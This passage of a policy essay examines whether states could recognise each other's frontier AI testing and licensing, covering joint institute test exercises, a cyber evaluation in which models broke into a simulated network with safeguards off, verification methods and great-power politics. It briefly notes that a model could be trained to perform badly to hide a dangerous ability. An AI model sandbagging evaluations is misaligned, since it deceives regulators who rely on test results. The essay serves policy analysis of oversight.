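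California would not find the EU's incident rules fully equivalent either. SB 53 requires a developer to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while the shortest deadline in the EU Code is two days. The EU, however, defines reportable incidents more broadly. Regulators could agree on one reporting form that used the broader definition and the shorter deadline in each case. Such a common standard for incident reports would probably be easier to agree on than a finding that the two laws were equivalent.

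## Can one state rely on another's tests of a frontier model?

When a state accepts another's test results but not its licences, the two governments only have to agree on facts. For example, Belmar can accept Arden's finding that Kestrel's model completed six of ten simulated cyberattacks and still decide for itself whether to allow the model.

Agreeing on the fact is hard because a result of six out of ten means little until Belmar knows how Arden ran the test. Belmar needs to know which model Arden tested, because developers update models often, sometimes without changing the name, and may also offer compressed copies that perform differently. It also needs to know what tools the model had and how large its computing budget was. Testers usually count this budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

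Belmar must also know whether the test was run with the model's safeguards on, meaning the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. A test with safeguards off estimates what someone could do after stealing the weights or bypassing the filters, while a test with them on is closer to what an ordinary customer could do. Belmar might want the first test before it lets Kestrel publish the weights and the second before it lets Kestrel sell access.

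Belmar also needs to know whether Arden's testers examined the model's internal workings or only typed in questions and read the answers. If Arden reports only that the model passed, Belmar needs the pass mark and the number of attempts. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, and the model succeeded in three. If its true success rate is 30%, an institute that made only three attempts would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing no success. An attacker who made ten would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

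### Three institutes test the same model

Governments have some experience comparing their tests. In November 2024 ten of them, counting the EU as one, set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. By mid-2025 it had run three joint exercises, all meant to improve methods rather than decide whether any model was safe.

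For the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone can download. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores each institute obtained on two public tests, one of school maths problems and one of reading comprehension. The reading test includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up.

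| Institute | Maths problems (% correct) | Reading comprehension (score out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before correction) | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The maths scores were at first more than five points apart, although all three institutes used the same basic method. When they shared their code and the model's answers, they found that their programs picked out the final answer from the model's text in different ways and that they had set different limits on how much the model could write while reasoning. After they corrected for these differences, the scores nearly matched.

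The scores on the reading test differed by more than nine points, although nobody had made a mistake. The American institute told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, while the other two gave it only basic instructions. If this had been a test of weapons knowledge and Belmar refused any model that scored above 80, Belmar would have approved the model on the British result and refused it on the American one. For dangerous abilities, the higher score is usually the better guide, because criminals will also work to improve their instructions.

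Sharing code and records can fix the first kind of gap. Fixing the second requires institutes to agree on how much effort to put into testing, and a state that wants its developer's model to look safe has a reason to put in less.

### More languages and harder tasks

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has separate chapters on nine languages, including Cantonese and Telugu. A host state whose citizens speak Kiswahili cannot assume that safeguards tested in English will protect them equally well.

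The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and use tools to carry out a task. This is closer to what a licensing state would need to know about a frontier model. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes two strands. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which tested two models as agents across nine languages and about 1,500 tasks. Britain led the other, where three members ran two public sets of cybersecurity tasks on two other models.

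In the fraud and leakage strand, one agent behaved safely in at most about 57% of tasks in any language, and the other in at most about 35%. The earlier exercise tested ordinary conversation, and the best rates were around 99%. The models and topics differed, so the comparison is rough, but a good result in conversation is weak evidence that a model will behave safely as an agent.

The institutes also used two other models to assess whether the agents had behaved safely, and compared the results with human reviewers' judgments. One model disagreed with the reviewers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%. In most languages, the models were more lenient than the reviewers. Belmar should therefore ask who or what marked Arden's test, especially if Arden used a model to mark thousands of answers that no person read.

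In the cyber strand, the three members began with identical settings, including ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. The institute warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and it didn't for Claude Mythos Preview, whose results in 2026 were still improving at 100 million tokens. A token limit that was more than enough in 2025 could make a newer model look much safer than it is.

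Technical faults can have the same effect. The two models ran into bugs in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved those tasks by another route, but some of the failures may have been due more to the bugs than to the models' abilities. Belmar would find such faults only if Arden let it read the full records of what the model did.

### Who runs the tests?

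Taking part in a joint exercise does not give a state the ability to test models independently. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the roles of all ten members in the three exercises and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya helped annotate results and later designed new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record that it ran a model.

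Adan and colleagues argue that independent evaluators must be free to choose their methods and publish their findings, able to run and repeat the tests, and equipped with the resources to continue over time. A state without these conditions would accept Arden's results mainly because it could not check them. A recognition agreement between a state that tests and a state that only receives results would be mutual in name only. Belmar could improve its position by insisting on the right to repeat a sample of Arden's tests, with enough computing power and access to do so.

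The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has started to write down shared methods. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators who compare models mark all answers the same way, but allows them to vary the instructions between models when they want to find out the most each can do. This is a sensible response to the 2024 reading test.

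But the document covers only existing tests that a computer can mark. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to get around safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't, and how to interpret results. These matter most for deciding whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, so Arden and Belmar would have to agree on their own methods for them.

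### The cyber test of December 2026

Any host state would want to know the result in the British AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026. The paper reports how three OpenAI models performed on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Security experts had reviewed the network's design, and the institute had not planted a way in for the models to find.

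GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out conditions that support a narrower conclusion than those figures might suggest on their own. A regulator in Belmar who read only the figures might conclude that any customer could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into any company.

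| Condition of the test | What it means for Belmar |
| --- | --- |
| Cyber safeguards off | The result concerns the model's ability, and an ordinary customer would get less help |
| More initial access to internal systems than intended, because of a set-up error | The test is closer to an attacker who is already inside than to one starting from outside |
| No security team responding | The result is no guide to whether defenders would notice and stop the model |
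| No internet access | The model may do better with it |
| A small network without cloud systems or real users | There were fewer ways in, but also less to search through |
| A version from before the release | OpenAI tightened the safeguards before launch |

Some of these conditions made the test easier than a real attack, and others made it harder. The institute considers the result "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do. It plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, which would remove the largest ambiguity. Despite the set-up error, the result is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, because the models still had to find their own way through a well-defended network. It is much weaker evidence about the product that customers in Belmar would use.

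OpenAI also offers approved security specialists a version of GPT-6.2 that refuses fewer requests. If Belmar accepted a test of the public version, it would have to make sure that it was not also admitting the specialist version.

Another tester, Irregular, got quite different results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on tasks that involve finding flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, and solved none in the top category, called "Elite". So a regulator could say that the model had passed or failed the hardest test available, depending on which laboratory's results it accepted. The results do not conflict, because the tests measure different things, but Arden and Belmar would have to name the test in their agreement.

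The British institute's findings support OpenAI's judgement that GPT-6.2 Astra reaches "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. OpenAI released the model with stronger safeguards and extra vetting for some users. Belmar could accept every figure in the institute's report and still decide that no model at that level should be on sale.

### What IT security regulators stopped accepting

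Governments have faced similar problems with ordinary software and hardware. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, about 30 countries accept each other's security certificates for products such as firewalls and operating systems. The developer states which threats the product should resist and under what conditions. A licensed laboratory then tests the product against that statement, and a national body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

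Evaluations have seven levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, not necessarily that the product is more secure. In 2002, Windows 2000 received a certificate at EAL4, but the requirements assumed that users were well managed and not hostile, which is not true on the internet. A buyer who saw only the level could easily have misunderstood what the certificate covered.

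Members accepted certificates up to EAL4 under the May 2000 version of the arrangement, which they replaced in September 2014. They now recognize ordinary evaluations only up to EAL2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. They can recognize higher levels if the laboratory strictly follows a "collaborative protection profile", a shared set of requirements for one type of product that experts from governments, laboratories and companies write together.

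Members narrowed the arrangement because they wanted results that other laboratories could reproduce and compare. At the higher levels, results depended heavily on the evaluators' judgement and on how the developer had described the product, so two firewalls could both reach EAL4 after quite different tests. The evaluations were also slow and expensive, and a product might be out of date by the time it was certified. A smaller group of European countries kept a separate agreement that recognizes higher levels, which suggests that evaluators can rely more on each other's judgement when they work together closely.

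Tests of frontier models depend on judgement at least as much as an EAL4 evaluation does. If licensing states followed the 2014 approach, they would automatically accept results from tests whose questions, settings and marking they had agreed in advance, and review more open-ended tests case by case. Automatic acceptance would work for a standard test of biological knowledge, but it would not cover much of what an expert team discovers by trying new approaches.

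Shared tests for AI would also become too easy quickly. The British institute spent five months building a test called Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but a model solved it the first time the institute used it. If an international committee took two years to agree on a cyber test, every new model might be able to pass it by then. States could instead agree on how their institutes design and report tests, and let the institutes change the tasks as often as necessary.

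The Common Criteria arrangement has another limit that would matter for AI. Members, even close allies, may refuse to recognize one another's certificates for products they want to use to protect classified information.

### Washington decides who may test

All of this assumes that institutes can access the model. Britain and the United States signed a partnership on testing in April 2024, but Britain's access became uncertain in 2026 because the Trump administration asked developers to withhold unreleased models. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had dropped the request. According to The Straits Times, the administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, so the purpose of the request is unclear.

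The reversal made a difference within weeks. According to Constantin, the British institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released it. OpenAI published its safety report on the model on 17 November, and the institute published its findings on 1 December. If the request had still stood, the institute would probably have had to wait for the release, and might never have tested the model with its safeguards off.

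Those dates also show that another state's test results can arrive too late for a licensing decision. Britain finished testing only four days before OpenAI published its safety report, and the public saw the British results two weeks after that. A third country that waited for them would have made its decision after the release. To make test results useful for licensing, institutes would have to share them privately and quickly, and developers would have to give the institutes more than a few days.

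A home state can threaten recognition by asking a developer to stop sharing models with the other state, and this is particularly hard to guard against because it requires no change in the law. Arden could keep its treaty with Belmar while quietly asking Kestrel to stop sending models. Belmar should therefore ask that any agreement on test results say that Arden will not discourage developers from giving Belmar access, and that Belmar may stop accepting Arden's results if that access ends.

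Two days after the *Telegraph*'s report, Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 agreement on AI security. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says they will work on compatible standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". Their institutes will regularly exchange findings on model capabilities and testing methods, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They can pass sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

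This comes closer to recognition than most official statements about frontier AI, but it commits neither country to accept the other's results. The word "recognition" applies to security practices, while coordinated tests are only something to explore. The secure channels may prove the most valuable part, because the British institute could use them to tell its Canadian counterpart how it tested a dangerous ability, which it could not safely publish. But working together would not solve the access problem, because so many of the leading models come from American companies.

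### What could the United States and China check?

Rival states have much more to hide from each other than allies do. The United States and China agreed at their May 2026 summit to start government talks on AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that disputes over access, verification and security could easily disrupt these talks.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a team of Chinese and Western researchers, consider what the United States and China might be able to verify. They start by turning broad aims into specific claims that someone could check. Such a claim might be that a developer ran an agreed test before release, or that a data centre did not train a model above a certain size, whereas "our models are safe" is too vague. The researchers then discuss three approaches, which they regard as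 complementary.

Oversight-based verification relies on people and institutions, such as inspectors who examine records or interview staff. It is the most familiar approach and the most likely to expose developers' secrets.

Proof-based verification tries to avoid this by giving the other side technical evidence for a claim without the underlying data. A simple version could show that a developer released the same model that its government tested. During the test, Kestrel would run the model's weights through a standard formula that produces a short code, and give the code to both governments. Changing even one number in the weights would change the code. An inspector trusted by both sides could later run the formula on the weights in Kestrel's data centre and compare the codes, without Belmar seeing the weights.

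The code would prove that the model was the same, but not that it was safe. More advanced methods can in principle prove that a hidden model got a certain score on a test, but producing the proof takes far more computing than running the test. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms they discuss vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

The third approach, infrastructure-based verification, monitors the chips and data centres that models depend on. Frontier training needs a great deal of hardware and electricity, so it is easier to observe than code. Monitoring might support a claim about how much computing a developer used, but it would show much less about what the finished model could do. Each country would also worry that the other's monitoring equipment could be used to spy on it.

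Secrecy rules out the most reliable kind of testing. Chinese and American institutes are very unlikely to receive unreleased models from each other's countries with the safeguards off. Neither institute would want to show the other its best test questions about biological weapons, which could themselves help someone build one. Military models and classified tests would almost certainly be off limits.

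A sealed test could get around part of this. The model and the questions would go into a computer that neither side could look inside, and only the score would come out. But judging by the joint exercises, the score would be hard to trust. The institutes found their errors by reading each other's code and the model's answers, which a sealed computer would prevent. It would also make it difficult to adjust the instructions, as the American team did to get its higher reading score. And a government that wanted to hide a dangerous ability could submit a version of the model trained to do badly.

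Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, weigh the risk that joint work will advance dangerous abilities, leak sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for rivals to work on together. Fort (2024) makes a similar distinction in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, considering safety thresholds for frontier models best suited to like-minded countries and suggesting incident response plans as a subject for the United States and China.

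Each side can already test the other's public models without permission, by downloading published weights or opening an ordinary account. The two governments could compare results on those models to see how far their methods agree, much as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did with Llama. They would learn little about unreleased models, but they would learn whether they could agree on what a test had found when neither had anything to hide.

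## Would recognition break the deadlock between licensing states?

Recognition could help governments that want similar protection from frontier AI but can't agree on a text. In late 2026 the bigger obstacle is that the United States, home to the leading developers, opposes most of the binding rules that other governments want. Other states would struggle to recognize an American regime that has no statute behind it.

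### What governments asked for in 2026

In September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, a group led by Norway and Finland called for tighter control of frontier models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later, and the statement remained open to others. The signatories wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access, and governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

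This is much closer to a common standard than to recognition. But when Stanciuc wrote, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, so neither of the two countries that produce the most capable models was on the list.

Britain, France and Japan did sign a second text, in Paris on 9 November, along with six other governments and nine companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies. The American and Chinese governments and the European Commission did not sign. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format.

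The signatories also promised strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". That wording would let Britain write its own standard or accept a French one. "Recognized" might also mean only that a national authority had endorsed a standard written by a private body. The signatories therefore agreed to work on common testing methods but left each government to decide which standards count. That probably made the declaration easier to sign, but it does not require any government to accept another's approval of a model.

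Canada wants a permanent body, the Technology Stability Board. The idea goes back at least to the G7 summit in June, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a forum for countries to set standards. Prime Minister Mark Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board (Hemmadi, 2026). In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate models before release (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). By 3 December he was calling for something "very quickly" (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

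The comparison with finance only partly holds. The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009 to coordinate financial regulators, and the United States and China both belong to it. Its members review each other's progress, but its charter creates no legal obligations and it does not inspect banks. A board that evaluated unreleased models would need access to developers' most valuable secrets, far more access than governments gave the financial board. A board that only reviewed how well each country's regulator worked would be more like the financial one and easier to set up.

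Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN in September that Britain would seek shared global principles and standards to provide transparency and access, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that Britain's planned agreement, the Manchester Compact, would cover external safety checks, incident reporting and people's ability to intervene. Politico's reporting, summarized in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing" that faces American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable.

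Britain also intends to seek this agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order suits a common standard, because Parliament can then write the agreed text into law. But it makes mutual recognition harder, because a government with no frontier licence of its own can accept foreign ones but has none to offer in return.

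The European Union has renewed its push for a global pact since the American midterm elections in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that the EU hopes a weakened President Trump and voters' anger at technology companies will make agreement more likely. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to work with Congress on global AI governance but expected it to take time.

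The Trump administration has argued against new rules for most of the year. In September it hosted G20 ministers in North Carolina and launched the Carolina Principles, which urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). He accepted in the same remarks that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, and had said earlier that month that guardrails were acceptable if they did not leave the US far behind China.

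The administration has nevertheless restricted particular models, as it did in June. So it seems to object less to government control than to lasting rules that would bind Washington as well as developers. Recognition might suit the administration better than a treaty, but its partners would be recognizing decisions that it can make and reverse without publishing its reasons.

China has presented itself as a supporter of global governance. In its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the Chinese government backed discussions on an international AI institution within the UN, insisted that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Carney and President Xi Jinping agreed on 17 November 2026 to strengthen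 cooperation, but the Canadian account included no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026).

China's emphasis on sovereignty is compatible with mutual recognition, but its objection to exclusive groups would apply to most recognition agreements that Western governments are likely to sign.

### Two companies disagree about a yardstick

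Governments that agreed on the need for a common standard would still have to decide what to measure. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

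Their suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A lower score means better prediction. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. (More exactly, perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the words that came next.) The measure would appeal to a regulator because a computer can calculate it quickly, nobody has to judge the model's answers, and the test does not become too easy the way a fixed set of exam questions does.

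Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards for success. Developers close to the limit would have a strong reason to use this training because it can make a model much better at tasks such as breaking into computer networks without making it much better at predicting text.

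Kaplan's objection seems right for any limit based on perplexity alone, although perplexity could still be useful alongside tests of dangerous abilities. The dispute is also unusually easy to settle, because the two companies are based in the same country, employ people who understand the measurements, and both say they want to slow down when safeguards are inadequate. Governments would negotiate with less technical knowledge and more conflicting interests.

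Recognition would let states avoid agreeing on a single measure. Arden could limit perplexity while Belmar kept its cyber test. But before accepting Arden's licences, Belmar would need to know whether models within Arden's limit also passed the cyber test. It could try both measures on a few existing models and look for a pattern. If Kestrel then trained its next model with far more reinforcement learning, the pattern might no longer hold, and Belmar would have to check again.

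### The case for starting without a common text

Recognition still has an important practical advantage because a single government can begin it. Belmar can accept certain approvals from Arden without waiting for Corvia, and often without a new treaty. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of senators voting, whereas a regulator with the right powers can accept foreign rules on its own. The American derivatives regulator did so for six jurisdictions in one day.

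Two states can also test whether their rules differ in practice, which a committee drafting a global text would have to guess. Britain and Canada, for example, could each assess the same five models and compare their decisions. They might find that a clause their lawyers had disputed for months made no difference to any decision. Other governments could then join an arrangement that already had a track record.

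Refusals would also do less damage to recognition than to a single standard. Suppose that six states are considering a common standard that fails if any of them refuses it, and that each has an 80% chance of accepting. If their decisions are independent, the standard has about a 26% chance of success. If the six states instead made 30 separate decisions about each other's regimes, each with an 80% chance of being favourable, on average 24 would succeed. Governments influence one another, so the real decisions would not be independent, but the example shows why negotiators who expect a few refusals might prefer recognition.

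Some governments care more about sovereignty than speed. Recognition leaves their statutes unchanged, and both the Trump administration and the Chinese government could find it easier to defend at home than a global licensing authority.

### Thirty determinations

The counterargument is that recognition postpones the disagreement. To decide whether Arden's regime is good enough, Belmar has to ask which dangers it covers, how much risk it tolerates, what evidence it demands and whether it would actually stop a release. Negotiators drafting a common standard would face almost the same questions, but they would discuss them once, with everyone present. Under recognition, each pair of governments would have to discuss them separately, with each assessing the other's regime.

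The number of one-way determinations grows quickly. If *n* states each judge the regimes of all the others, they make *n*(*n* − 1) determinations, so three states need six, six need 30 and ten need 90. A seventh state joining the first six adds 12, because it has to judge six regimes and six governments have to judge its own. These are upper limits, since some states will not assess a country that has no frontier developers. Determinations also need repeating when rules change. If each of the six states changed its rules substantially once a year, the others would have up to 30 determinations to review every year.

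The 30 are not equally important either. Suppose the six are the United States, China, the EU, Britain, Canada and South Korea, each with a licensing regime. Five determinations would decide whether the others accept American approvals, and those five would cover most of the leading models. Ten would involve the United States on one side or the other, and another eight would involve China but not the United States. If neither country took part, only 12 would be left. In the 80% example, the six failures would therefore probably cluster around the two countries whose approvals matter most.

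A determination is also one government's public verdict on another, which makes it more diplomatically awkward than a failed negotiation, where the parties can blame each other. If the EU formally found that oversight of frontier models in the United States, its largest ally, was inadequate, the White House would probably treat the finding as a trade dispute. Officials who expect that reaction may delay the decision or approve a regime they privately doubt. They may also use the decision to extract unrelated concessions. The EU and the United States argued for more than three years over clearing houses, and Swiss stock exchanges lost their EU recognition over a treaty unrelated to how well Switzerland supervised them.

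Members could share some of this work. A Technology Stability Board with expert staff could examine each regime once and send its report to every member, replacing 30 investigations with six. Members would still make up to 30 decisions, but they would base them on the same facts. If the board published its findings, governments would also find it harder to present a political refusal as a technical one.

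### When do great powers agree on standards?

*All Politics Is Global* (2007), by the political scientist Daniel Drezner, is useful for judging whether any of this would work. It argues that effective global regulation depends on agreement between the great powers, which it defines as the governments with the largest internal markets, at the time the United States and the EU. Smaller states, campaigners and international organizations can affect how governments negotiate, but in Drezner's account they rarely determine the result.

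Whether the great powers agree depends largely on adjustment costs, meaning what it would cost each one's firms and citizens to change to a different rule. Every government wants the others to adopt its standard, because then the others bear those costs. A government with a large market can hold out longer, since its firms can survive on domestic sales. The great powers coordinate when each would gain more from a shared rule than it would lose by changing. They can then use access to their markets to get smaller countries to adopt the rule.

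Drezner distinguishes four outcomes, depending on whether the great powers agree and whether other states and groups share their aims.

| | Others broadly share the great powers' aims | Others object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Great powers agree | Harmonized standards, which nearly everyone adopts | Club standards, which the great powers write in a small forum and press on the rest |
| Great powers disagree | Rival standards, with each power recruiting allies | Sham standards, which governments sign but nobody enforces |

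Drezner's main example of club standards is finance, where rich countries used small bodies, including the forerunner of the Financial Stability Board, instead of organizations in which every country had a voice. His main example of rival standards is genetically modified food. The United States and the EU disagreed about how cautious to be, and each tried to persuade other countries to follow its approach.

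Frontier AI at the end of 2026 looks most like the bottom row. The United States discourages new rules, the EU has binding ones, and China is promoting its own organization. On Drezner's account, a declaration signed mainly by middle-sized countries will not produce an effective global standard, however many of them sign. Because its wording is voluntary, the Paris text could even become a sham standard if the signatories never agree on the framework they promised.

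Recognition can reduce the adjustment each state has to make, because each keeps its own law. If Washington and Brussels wanted much the same protection but neither was willing to rewrite its statutes, recognition might produce agreement where harmonization had failed. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, came close to describing that situation in September when she compared regulation in Europe with court cases in the United States: "The differences are not so big when we look at it in practice". Stan reports that Virkkunen also counted hundreds of American state laws.

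Stan tested this against Meta's settlement with 51 attorneys general, which requires the company to limit teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook. The settlement shows that American courts can produce strict rules, but it is poor evidence about frontier models. Lawsuits usually follow harm, and regulators want to find out whether a model can help with biological weapons before anyone is hurt. On such risks, the EU and the United States still differ over whether government should have a standing power to demand evidence. Recognition would require the EU either to accept much weaker guarantees or to insist that the United States create new ones. In the second case, the adjustment costs would return as conditions for recognition.

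Recognition could also strengthen rival blocs. The United States might accept approvals only from governments that followed the Carolina Principles, while the EU accepted only those from governments with laws like its own. Countries such as Japan or Singapore would then be pressed to choose between them, and developers would have two or three large markets, each with its own approval, instead of a single market. That would still involve less duplication than a separate licence in every country, but it would not resolve the disagreement between the great powers.

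Drezner's theory fits AI imperfectly because it measures power by market size. The EU has a large market but few frontier developers, and a developer can be dangerous before it sells anything. The US government can decide who sees an unreleased model in a way no European regulator can. This makes American participation even more important than the theory implies.

Preferences can also change. The new Congress might want federal testing rules, and a serious accident could make voters demand them. But Trump can veto a bill, and people who oppose data centres won't necessarily support a particular licensing law. The EU's optimism about the midterms is a reasonable guess about the direction of American politics but a much less reasonable forecast for 2027.

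### One institution or many?

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp asked whether a single international organization or many overlapping ones should govern AI. They drew on the history of other international regimes, including those for trade and the environment. A network of recognition agreements is fairly fragmented, so their arguments apply to it directly.

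On their account, a central body has more political influence, avoids duplicated work, and makes participation easier for states with too few diplomats to attend a dozen forums at once. This counts against recognition. Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration, but it is hard to imagine its government running its own assessments of American, Chinese and European regimes. Under pure recognition, small countries would mostly accept whatever the larger ones decided.

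But central institutions tend to be slow and hard to change. The first round of world tariff negotiations, in 1947, involved about two dozen countries and took months, while the Uruguay Round involved more than 120 and took over seven years. Cihon and colleagues also argue that strict rules discourage states from joining, while rules that every state will accept are often too weak to matter. Recognition does better on both points because two states with strict regimes can go ahead without waiting for the least willing government.

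They find the evidence on forum shopping more mixed. When several institutions deal with the same subject, a government can take its case to the most favourable one. This sometimes helps when one forum is blocked, as when governments that could not get a strong statement at the G20 tried at the UN instead. But it could work badly in a recognition network. If Kestrel could enter Belmar's market with a licence from either Arden or Corvia, it would apply wherever it expected the more lenient examination.

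Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to persist for now and recommended watching whether the separate institutions began to organize themselves. So far there are only modest signs of that. The Paris signatories want to build on existing frameworks and the network of testing institutes, but Canada, Britain and China are each promoting something new. Recognition would be one way to connect these separate efforts, since it gives regulators an agreed reason to rely on each other's work. It would be a weak substitute for a central body in an emergency, when somebody has to convene governments within hours.

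### A club of similar states

Governments with similar aims could avoid much of the deadlock by starting among themselves. The day after government heads met AI executives at the G7 in June, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, described a consensus on finding a way to align standards "between the democracies", according to Hemmadi. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind went further and called for an American-led coalition, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Carney agreed that the United States could lead one, but the meeting produced no binding commitments.

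Companies that ask governments to write standards will want influence over them. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the companies' offer, provided that governments and civil society were involved and the results were enforceable. Without those conditions, members of a club might recognize each other's approval of rules that the developers had largely written.

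If Washington does not want to lead or join, other countries could form a club without it. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a private meeting in Ottawa where policy specialists argued for such a coalition, possibly led by Canada. It also reports doubts about the coalition's leverage, including whether a call from Carney for a pause would have any effect.

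A club of host states would have more influence if its members recognized each other's reviews of outsiders. If Arden refused to join, Belmar could examine Kestrel's model and Corvia could accept the result, so Kestrel would need one foreign approval instead of two. The members would share scarce testers, and one refusal would close both markets. To prevent Kestrel from choosing the more lenient examiner, the club could assign each new model to a member by rotation. The club would still need a minimum standard, but only a small group of like-minded governments would have to agree on it.

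This could work reasonably well for models that a developer sells as a service. Britain, Canada, France and Japan have already signed the same declaration, and together they are a large enough market to matter to most developers. The main risk is retaliation. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. A club that delayed an American model could expect a similar threat, and some members might give in.

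But the club would have no more power than a single host state over what Kestrel does inside Arden, or over the model weights Kestrel publishes. The club's members could not compel Kestrel to hand over an unreleased model if Arden told the company not to. The same problems would arise with a Chinese developer, and many of the best downloadable models are Chinese.

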